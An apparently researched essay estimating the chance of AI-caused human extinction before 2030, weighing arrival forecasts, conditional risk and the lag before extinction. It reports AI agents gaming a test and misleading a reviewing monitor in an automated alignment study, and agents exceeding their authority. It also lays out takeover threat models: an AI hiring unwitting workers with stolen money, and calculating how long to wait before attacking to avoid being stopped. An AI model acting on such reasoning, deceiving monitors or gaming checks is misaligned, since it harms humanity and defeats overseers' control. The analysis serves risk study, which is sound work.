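The first reason to expect a short lag is that people could do the physical work before robots can. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* suggests that an AI could hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire workers. They would not need to know what the work was for. Every country already has people the AI could hire, so it could attack without first building millions of machines. But it would also have to deceive more people, any of whom might become suspicious.

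The AI also might not need a complete robot economy before attacking. Most of today's data centres, power stations and chips serve human customers. If those customers were dead, the AI would have far more computing power and electricity than it needed, and could go without new chips for as long as the old ones lasted. It would need only enough robots to keep some power stations and data centres running, and to build the rest of an economy before the equipment wore out. It might reach that point a few years sooner than full self-sufficiency. Attacking then would be very risky, however, because the AI would have to rebuild chip manufacturing without any of the people who know how.

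An AI that expected people to shut it down next week might risk a failed attack, since it would have little to lose. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 can wait partly because it has no rival. A system that feared a competitor, or whose makers had begun to suspect it, might attack long before it was ready.

A good enough planner could shorten every stage of this process. The industrial growth in *AI 2027* needs something close to the AI that Scott Alexander imagines, which could advance technology by a century in a year. Astral Codex Ten gives reasons why such an AI might come long after AGI. Training data may help AI reach the human level more than exceed it, and a system that beats experts at some tasks may be foolish at others. A forecaster who measures the time to extinction from the first superhuman agents has to include the wait for this more capable AI.

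### Reasons for a long lag

Like Cotra, Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that an AI would defeat itself by destroying the people and supply chains it depends on. A real superintelligence would also have reason to be cautious because it would know that it had learned about the physical world secondhand, from texts, videos and audio.

The blogger apxhard argues in *Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that an AI could never be completely sure it understood the system of people and machines that keeps it running. Replacing the whole system at once could destroy the AI, so apxhard concludes that even an AI with no concern for people should help them thrive.

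An AI's dependence on people is a strong argument against sudden replacement, but the AI could replace them gradually. It could let robots run one power station, then one region's grid, and find out what went wrong while human engineers were still available to fix it. With each successful test, it would have less reason to keep people. Dependence is therefore a better reason to expect a delay of years or decades than to expect permanent safety. Keeping people would also be risky for the AI, because they might switch it off or build a rival.

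How long an AI should wait before attacking depends on the risk of failing if it attacks too early and the risk of being stopped while it waits. Suppose an AI wants to kill everyone eventually and has no other reason to hurry. An attack now would have a 20% chance of failing, and each year spent building robots would halve that chance. Each year, there is also a 3% chance that people stop the AI before it attacks. Its best plan is to wait two years, because a third year would lower the chance of failure by only 2.5 percentage points, from 5% to 2.5%, while adding another 3% risk of being stopped.

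Suppose the AI has captured governments so thoroughly that the yearly risk to it from people is only 0.1%. Its best plan is then to wait seven years before attacking. If that risk were 15% a year, it should attack at once. These numbers are invented, but the comparison is a reason to expect a longer lag after a secure takeover than after a contested one. Most people may therefore have a better chance of being alive at the end of 2029 if AI takes over quietly in 2028 than if it has to fight.

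Some routes to extinction involve no attack. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) predicts that AI will surpass humans across the board in roughly five years. It suggests that people could then lose all power and die out, either quickly, after something like the events in *AI 2027*, or more gradually. In a gradual version, people might hand over jobs, companies and government decisions until they could no longer secure what they need to live. That could be just as final, but it is very unlikely to finish within three years.

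Extinction within a few months of superhuman agents appearing is possible, but seems to require an AI that is desperate, reckless or able to skip most of the physical preparation. A lag of several years fits better with a competent AI that wants to survive, and it leaves more time to build factories and supply chains. An estimate of extinction risk before 2030 can reasonably give most of the weight to the longer lag and some to a rushed attack.

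### Losing control before 2030 and dying afterwards

The point of no return could easily come before the deadline even if extinction doesn't. *AI 2027* places extinction two and a half years after the point of no return.

| Event in the race ending | Date | Before 2030? |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Yes |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | Yes |
| Humans lose their last plausible chance of control | End of 2027 | Yes |
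| People know that AI could overpower them | Late 2029 | Yes |
| AI openly attacks | Mid-2030 | No |
| Extinction | Mid-2030 | No |

On 31 December 2029, almost everyone in the scenario is alive. Medicine can cure most diseases, poverty has ended, and people receive a luxurious income without having to work. Most people think the alignment problem has been solved. A forecast of extinction before 2030 would be false, and a forecast of takeover before 2030 might look false too, because politicians still hold office and appear to make the decisions. Anyone who wanted to prevent the later deaths would have had to act by the end of 2027.

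Extinction might also never happen, since an AI in full control might have some use for people or no reason to kill them. In the race ending, Consensus-1 keeps copies of its victims' brains for study or possible revival, which would take only slightly more resources than keeping a few people alive. A takeover without extinction would be permanent, and most people would consider it a disaster, but it would not count towards an extinction estimate.

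The invented forecast used earlier shows how much the probability can depend on which event is counted. It gave takeover-capable AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 15% in 2029. If every arrival is mid-year, half of them lead to a point of no return within three months, and half of those takeovers eventually kill everyone, then the chance that humans permanently lose control before 2030 is 20%, and the chance that AI arriving before 2030 eventually causes extinction is 10%. Neither figure depends on how long extinction takes after humans lose control.

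The chance of extinction before 2030 depends heavily on how long extinction would take after superhuman agents arrive. If the last deaths come three months after arrival, the chance is the full 10%. It falls to 6.25% if they come after one year, to 2.5% after two years and to zero after three. Two people who both expected a three-year lag and agreed about everything else would therefore give different answers if one was asked for the chance of losing control this decade (20%) and the other for the chance of extinction (0%).

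## Whether early arrival makes disaster more likely

The invented example earlier used the same conditional risk, 25%, for every year in which takeover-capable AI might arrive. But if it arrives in 2027 rather than 2040, there will have been less alignment research, governments will have had less time to prepare, and there will be fewer computer chips for the AI to run on.

If early arrival is more dangerous, an early forecast raises the estimate of extinction before 2030 both by making arrival before 2030 more likely and by increasing the risk of extinction given arrival. Suppose a forecaster moves 10 percentage points of probability from arrival in 2040 to arrival in 2028, and a quarter of the extinctions that follow arrival in 2028 would be complete before 2030. If the risk of extinction given arrival is 25%, the move adds about 0.6 percentage points to the estimate, because arrival in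 2040 contributed nothing to it. If the risk is 50% for arrival in 2028, the move adds 1.25 points.

The deadline determines which of these effects matters more. Over a century, delaying arrival from 2028 to 2040 hardly changes whether it happens in time, so timing matters mainly through the conditional risk. If the deadline is the end of 2029, the same delay reduces the risk of that arrival causing extinction before the deadline to zero.

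### People whose risk estimate depends on the date

Few people have stated how their estimate of extinction risk from superintelligence depends on when it is built. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gives an 80% chance of human extinction if someone builds superintelligence with anything resembling current techniques. If superintelligence is 30 years away, the commenter can see a good argument for less than 25%, because people would have more time to find better alignment techniques. AI might also work quite differently by then, so the extra time for alignment research may not account for the whole difference.

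Another forum writer gave a full set of estimates some years ago. They are for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction.

| When AGI arrives | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of existential catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

This writer's estimate of the overall risk comes to about 50%. It would rise only to 60% if the writer became certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030. The chance of arrival in those years would rise from 8% to 100%, so almost all of the increase in any estimate of pre-2030 risk would come from the higher chance of arrival.

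For the commenter, the conditional risk matters far more. Someone who shared those views and gave superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving soon and an 80% chance of arriving in 30 years would have an average conditional risk of at most 36%. Using that average for early arrival would understate the risk by more than half. A forecaster with only one figure for conditional risk therefore needs to know whether it describes AI built in the next three years or AI built at any time.

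### The case for higher risk

The simplest argument that early arrival makes disaster more likely is that alignment research takes time. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies built it in 2027. AI agents repeatedly exceeded their authority in 2026. This is good evidence that companies can't yet reliably align their systems, but weak evidence about whether more capable ones would kill everyone. Thirteen more years would give researchers many more chances to find out which methods fail, though they would not guarantee a solution.

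Governments are also unprepared. In June, Amodei worried that their first steps on AI were at least a year behind the technology. Mother Jones reports that independent auditing is slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. For now, AI companies decide how much access evaluators get. If AI becomes dangerous in 2027, governments may have to respond before they have any right to inspect the systems.

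Companies are racing as well. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei admits that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while trying to make its rivals adopt better safety practices. A company with a large lead could spend months on safety, but it would lose that lead when it most needed it if China stole its training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe, and maybe the model itself.

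It is less clear that waiting would reduce racing. The forum writer with the table of estimates thought delay might hurt coordination, because the companies leading by then might not care about alignment at all. The writer still expected delay to help slightly, because it would probably bring more warning incidents.

Early arrival could also be correlated with higher risk without causing it. If superhuman AI arrives in 2027, it will probably be because AI greatly sped up its own development. Such rapid improvement would be dangerous in any year, because people would have little time to find a fault in one system before its successor arrived. A law that postponed the process to 2032 would give researchers five more years to prepare, but the process might be just as fast once it started.

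### The case for equal or lower risk

A shortage of chips could make an early arrival less sudden. When a company first builds an AI that can do research, the number of chips it has limits how many copies of the AI it can run and how many experiments those copies can perform. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every two years, it would be about 90 times as large in 2040 as in 2027. The same breakthrough in 2040 could produce a huge workforce of AI researchers almost at once.

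This advantage depends on the reason for the delay. If governments banned the training of new models but let companies keep buying chips, the jump in capabilities could be larger when training resumed. Nick Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and such a ban might be an example.

AI might also do the alignment research itself. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Scott Alexander imagines AIs as clever as Einstein putting the equivalent of centuries of human thought into the problem. They might solve it before anyone builds an AI that could kill everyone. Or people might learn how to make each generation of AI safe enough from the failures of the one before. In either case, the number of years before arrival would matter less than how much useful work AI did in that time.

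### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic tested a modest version of this idea in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the test, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in small AI models. The faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving way to a user's mistaken belief.

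Five agents worked on each fault in parallel, for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method.
2. A monitoring program, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests of the fault. It rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

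Chen and colleagues hid one more test from the agents. For each of the ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on that test. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents also did better than people. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On all seven faults the researchers worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But unlike the agents, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised it.

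In the trial most relevant to superhuman AI, a weaker model corrected a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at 14 points a year. A superintelligence would be much further ahead of whatever was correcting it.

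The experiment can't show that AI will solve alignment in time, because it used only faults that existing tests can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns about the rest of alignment research, where even people find it hard to tell good work from bad. Automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The company would then build its next system wrongly believing it was safe. This could happen even if the agents were not trying to sabotage anything.

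The agents were able to try so many methods because each took half an hour to train. Some faults may appear only when an AI works for days at a time, so testing for them could take much longer. If each trial took five days, five agents would need 150 days to complete 150 trials. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities for this reason. They also did not check whether their gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

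Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. Agents that were trying hard to avoid detection might have cheated more successfully.

The cheating does support another argument for early arrival, that people can still read much of present systems' reasoning. The monitoring program searched the agents' written reasoning, where some had openly described their plans. One called resubmitting an unchanged model "just a lottery". Later systems might reason in a form that people can't read, as the AI in *AI 2027* does from March 2027. But written reasoning is useful only if it is honest and reasonably complete, and a company may abandon it as soon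 as something else works better.

Overall, the conditional risk is probably higher if superhuman agents arrive early, though perhaps not by much. Readable reasoning and automated research could both help a company that was willing to stop and correct its systems, but a company that expected a rival to overtake it within weeks would find it hard to use either well.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

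A forecast of dangerous AI can lead people to delay it, and if enough people acted on the forecast, the AI would not arrive when the forecasters expected. Lifland and colleagues published their November dates together with a call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

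Later that summer and in September, OpenAI paused some of its training. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions followed misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents, so they are better evidence that incidents can slow a company than that forecasts can. Shelving a release also does little to slow research, because the company can keep using the model internally. By early December, Mowshowitz was already calling the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model.

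Amodei's proposals respond more directly to the speed of progress. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) reports that on 12 September he called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. As its title suggests, companies that agree among themselves to slow down could break competition law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him arguing that regulation would be more effective because it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

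Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that on 30 November he suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

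A single six-week delay barely changes a forecast for 2029, and it does not slow the frontier if another company is ahead. Repeated delays could matter much more. If getting from a superhuman AI researcher to takeover-capable AI took four more generations, a delay before each one would add 8 to 12 months. In the invented example, a one-year delay cut the chance of extinction before 2030 by two thirds.

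But there is no such law yet. Earlier in the autumn Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said Amodei's ideas were too new to be in the company's draft bill (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligent AI permanently. President Trump rejected Amodei's first proposal, and China's leader Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

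Alarm about short timelines could even make superhuman AI arrive sooner. Clarke's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports a worry that dramatic timelines could encourage fatalism, or reckless acceleration to win the race. A government that believes superintelligence is a year away may decide to build it first. Trump's reply to Amodei, "whoever wins AI wins", suggests this is a realistic possibility.

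### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Because the AI Futures Project's August and November forecasts leave out any substantial deliberate slowdown, neither can go directly into a calculation of extinction before 2030. That calculation needs the chance of arrival in the world as it is:

P(arrival) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival despite a slowdown)

Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening, the overall chance of arrival is 50%. If a slowdown has only a 5% chance, the overall chance is 58%, just two percentage points below the forecast that assumes no slowdown.

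A slowdown is most likely when AI is advancing quickly, because fast progress frightens people. Suppose there is a 50% chance that progress is fast enough for a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody intervenes. Suppose also that fast progress has a 40% chance of prompting a slowdown that delays the arrival to a later year, and that nobody intervenes if progress is slower. The overall chance of a slowdown is then only 20%, but that possibility reduces the chance of arrival in 2027 by two fifths, from 50% to 30%.

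A slowdown could also begin after a superhuman AI researcher exists. Takeover-capable AI could then arrive years later than forecasters expected, even if they correctly predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Amodei's waiting period would apply at this stage because it limits how quickly companies can use one model to build the next.

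## How the estimate changes when the forecasts change

The formula for the probability of extinction before 2030 uses the chance that superhuman AI agents arrive in each year, the risk of extinction if they arrive, and the lag between arrival and extinction. No forecaster has published all of these numbers, so a calculation with real forecasts requires assumptions about the missing ones.

### Four forecasts as arrival dates

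None of the four forecasts below is specifically about takeover-capable AI, so each requires an assumption about how its milestone relates to a possible takeover. Most also require assumptions about individual years.

| Forecaster | Published figure | Assumed step to takeover-capable AI | Assumed arrival in 2027 | In 2028 | In 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028 | None | 50% | 15% | 10% |
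| Christiano | About 1 in 3 for superintelligence within a year | None | 33% | 22% | 15% |
| Metaculus | Median of October 2032 for the first general AI | One year | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| FRI's experts | Median of 2050 for AGI, if it comes this century | None | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |

For Lifland and colleagues, the table uses 50%, the midpoint of their range, and the figures for 2028 and 2029 are guesses. Christiano gave a number only for the first year, so the table repeats his one in three for each later year in which superintelligence has not yet arrived. His forecast needs no extra step, because the superintelligence Patel describes is powerful enough to overthrow the government.

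A wide lognormal curve around Metaculus's median gives a 5% chance of arrival in 2027, 10% in 2028 and 11% in 2029. But a system that can pass a Turing test and assemble a model car may be far from capable of taking over, so the table lists each arrival a year later. The experts' total of 3% is the middle of the 1% to 5% range estimated earlier. It doesn't include the added year because half the panel would also have to agree that AGI exists, which could take just as long.

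The first two forecasts also leave out any deliberate slowdown, so they are probably too high.

The two lags are lognormal curves with medians of one year and five years. Arrivals come in the middle of the year.

| Year of arrival | Time left before 2030 | Assumed chance that a short lag fits | Assumed chance that a long lag fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.5 years | 82% | 24% |
| 2028 | 1.5 years | 66% | 11% |
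| 2029 | 6 months | 24% | 1% |

With the dates from Lifland and colleagues, a short lag and a 10% conditional risk, the chance of extinction before 2030 is (50% × 82% + 15% × 66% + 10% × 24%) × 10%, or 5.3%. The conditional risks are assumptions too, and the next table repeats the calculation for every combination.

| Arrival forecast | Lag | 1% conditional risk | 10% conditional risk | 50% conditional risk |
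|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Short | 0.5% | 5.3% | 27% |
| Lifland and colleagues | Long | 0.14% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Christiano | Short | 0.5% | 4.6% | 23% |
| Christiano | Long | 0.11% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Metaculus | Short | 0.06% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Metaculus | Long | 0.007% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| FRI's experts | Short | 0.014% | 0.14% | 0.7% |
| FRI's experts | Long | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.12% |

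The highest result is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Only two of the 24 results exceed 10%, and both assume early arrival, a short lag and a 50% chance that takeover-capable AI eventually kills everyone. With the long lag, the conditional risk would have to be 73% to reach 10% using the dates from Lifland and colleagues, and 94% using Christiano's.

With the dates from Metaculus or FRI's panel, the risk stays below 10% under either lag. Even if takeover-capable AI were certain to kill everyone eventually, the short lag would give a risk of 5.7% with Metaculus's dates and 1.4% with the panel's. In four of the lowest results, the earlier guess of 0.04% for misuse is larger than the risk from takeover-capable AI.

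Kokotajlo's public statements show how easily a reader can skip the lag. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* reports that he gave superintelligence about a 50% chance by 2029, and disasters such as human extinction about a 70% chance on the present course. Multiplying the two gives 35%, which looks like a forecast of extinction this decade. If his 50% is spread evenly over 2027, 2028 and 2029, the formula gives 20% with the short lag and 4% with the long one. Even these are probably too high, since his 70% is not for extinction alone. (He has since moved to an earlier date, and Patel reports that he expects superintelligence in 2027.)

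### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from a 10% conditional risk and changes one input in each row.

| Change | Lifland and colleagues, short lag | Lifland and colleagues, long lag | Metaculus, short lag | Metaculus, long lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| Every arrival one year later | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.12% | 0.005% |
| Every arrival two years later | 1.2% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
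| Every lag one year longer | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.12% | 0.005% |
| Conditional risk ten times lower | 0.5% | 0.14% | 0.06% | 0.007% |

Delaying the arrival of takeover-capable AI by a year has the same effect as adding a year to the lag between its arrival and extinction, because only the date of the last deaths matters. Two people could therefore agree on the risk before 2030 even if one expects such AI in 2027 and a slow extinction, while the other expects it in 2028 and a faster one.

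A tenfold cut in the conditional risk always cuts the result tenfold, but the effect of delay depends on how much time was left. A two-year delay reduces the first column by a factor of about four and the second by a factor of about 27. With Metaculus's dates, the same delay reduces the estimate to zero, because no arrival then comes early enough. The table keeps the conditional risk fixed, although later arrival would probably lower it somewhat.

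Two years is a modest change for these forecasts. In December 2025 Kokotajlo tried replacing the accelerating growth of time horizons in the AI Futures Project's model with steady exponential growth. That alone moved his forecast date for an automated coder five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date became 2030.

The assumed step between milestones can affect the estimate as much as the date. In the same post, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 60% chance within three. Suppose an automated coder were certain to exist on 1 January 2027, and takeover became possible only with superintelligence. With the short lag and a 10% conditional risk, the chance of extinction before 2030 would be about 3.8%. If the automated coder itself were capable of takeover, the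 chance would rise to 8.6%.

Early arrivals may also have shorter steps. Among the group's simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have a feedback loop more aggressive than the one in *AI 2027*, compared with about 17% of all simulations. If early arrivals do have shorter steps, using the same step for every year makes the results for early coders too low. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that they do, because a late breakthrough would have more chips to run on.

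### Timing or conditional risk?

Replacing the panel's dates with those of Lifland and colleagues multiplies the estimate by 37 with the short lag and by 56 with the long one. Raising the conditional risk from 1% to 50% multiplies it by 50. Switching from the long lag to the short one multiplies it by four to nine. Across the full range of forecasts, timing and conditional risk therefore matter about equally, and the lag matters less.

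The range of conditional risks is not exaggerated. The superforecasters' median after the 2022 tournament was 1%, while Kokotajlo's figure for disaster is 70%.

In the tournament's forecasts for 2030, the AI experts' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters', and their median probability of AGI was nine times as high. Differences in conditional risk and lag together would account for the remaining factor of about 22. As before, ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what individuals believed.

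Among people who expect superhuman AI soon, timing explains much less of the disagreement about extinction. The estimates based on Christiano's forecast and on that of Lifland and colleagues differ by less than a third when the other inputs are the same. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at "not so far under" 50%, which isn't far from either forecast. If two people in this group disagree by a factor of ten about extinction before 2030, they probably disagree about whether AI would kill everyone, or how fast, and a better forecast of when it arrives would do little to settle that.

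### The same median, different risks

The formula needs more than a median arrival date. The two curves below are the narrow and wide ones used at the start to show how spread affects the chance of an early date. Both have their median in mid-2032. The last two columns assume a 10% conditional risk.

| Arrival curve | Arrival in 2027 | In 2028 | In 2029 | Extinction before 2030, short lag | Extinction before 2030, long lag |
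|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.05% | 2.4% | 9% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Wide | 5% | 11% | 11% | 1.4% | 0.25% |

The wide curve gives a little over twice the chance of arrival before 2030, but nearly four times the extinction risk with the short lag and seven times with the long one. The risk increases more because the wide curve's extra probability falls mostly in 2027 and 2028, when there is still time for extinction to follow.

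Real forecasters disagree about the spread as well. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, more than seven years after Metaculus's median for the first general AI. Yet he sees about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the curve assumed for Metaculus implies only about a 15% chance of general AI by then. The milestones differ, but Erdil's forecast probably implies a higher early risk despite its later median.

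A forecaster can also change the probability of early arrival without changing the median. In December 2025 Kokotajlo kept his model's median but moved probability towards the earliest and latest dates, because he did not fully trust the model. This gave him a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. With more probability on early dates, his estimate of any near-term danger should have risen, although the median alone would not show it.

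### Published calculations

Few publications try to work out how AI risk depends on timelines, and those that do use deadlines much later than 2030. The most useful is the post-tournament survey that Hadshar reports. When the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose about fourfold, to 1%.

That increase is proportionally smaller than the increase in the probability of AGI. They had given AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, so assuming it arrives by then multiplies that probability by almost eight. A 1% risk in 13% of cases accounts for 0.13 percentage points of their original estimate. The other 0.1 points would have to come from AI in worlds without AGI by 2070, or from inconsistency between answers to different questions.

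The survey also asked about extinction by 2200, again assuming AGI by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 1% for 2100 to 3% for 2200, and the experts' from 6% to 7%. Taken literally, the superforecasters' medians put two thirds of the extinction risk by 2200 after 2100, at least thirty years after AGI arrived. If the other third were spread evenly over the first thirty years, less than 3% of the total risk would fall within two and a half years of AGI's arrival, compared with 24% under the "long" lag in the table.

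That may be the clearest sign that superforecasters would consider even the lowest results in the table too high. But the question covered extinction from any cause, and the extra hundred years also allow more time for a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. The experts' answers are consistent with a much shorter lag.

The forum writer's estimates for each arrival period have no deadline, so certainty about an early arrival raises the total only a little. In the table of results for 2030, the chance of arrival rises 25-fold, from the panel's 3% to the 75% assumed for Lifland and colleagues, but the risk rises by more than that because the arrivals also come earlier within the period.

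### Counting the same evidence three times

Several prominent forecasts moved in the same direction in November 2026. These shifts were not fully independent, because Lifland and colleagues, Christiano and Patel were all responding partly to METR's report on Anthropic.

The forecasters also influence one another. Mother Jones calls the AI safety community "a small world" and notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Kokotajlo chose one of his inputs in August partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. People on forecasting platforms can read these forecasts before entering their own, and the AI Futures Project in turn cites a combined Metaculus and Manifold estimate when it surveys what others expect. Naam observes that other well-known charts of an approaching takeoff often use METR's time horizon concept and the same data.

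Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then reads METR's report and decides that its results are three times as likely if the researcher will arrive in 2027 as if it won't. Her odds should become 3 to 4, or a 43% chance.

Next she reads the new forecasts by Lifland and colleagues and by Christiano. If she treats each as fresh evidence of the same strength, she triples her odds twice more, to 27 to 4, or 87%. This doubles her probability and any extinction estimate that depends on arrival in 2027, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

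Ignoring the two forecasts would also be a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was also responding to hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems. Lifland and colleagues did their own calculations. If the added evidence from each forecast multiplied her odds by 1.2, they would be 4.3 to 4, or 52%.

Counting the report three times also magnifies any error in it. If a slow baseline had led METR to overestimate the acceleration, and the report should have multiplied the odds by only 1.5, the correct estimate would be 27%. Counting the report three times would give 46%.

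Averaging many forecasts doesn't solve the problem either. If *n* forecasts are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as this many independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, four forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that number above 1.25. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but there is evidence that forecasters' errors are correlated. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts and Todd himself also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were slightly too optimistic.

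Todd's finding is also a reason for caution about the sceptical forecasts. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament worked in teams and read each other's arguments, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The 88 who answered the extinction question therefore gave far fewer than 88 independent opinions. Their agreement could reflect good judgement, or an assumption about slow progress that most of them shared.

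Naam's figures come from work inside OpenAI and Google rather than from METR, so they could reveal a mistake that every reader of METR's charts has made. They cover only a few months and have problems of their own. But a year of similar data from several companies, whether it suggested earlier or later arrival, would be a better reason to change an arrival forecast than five more forecasts revised in response to METR's data.
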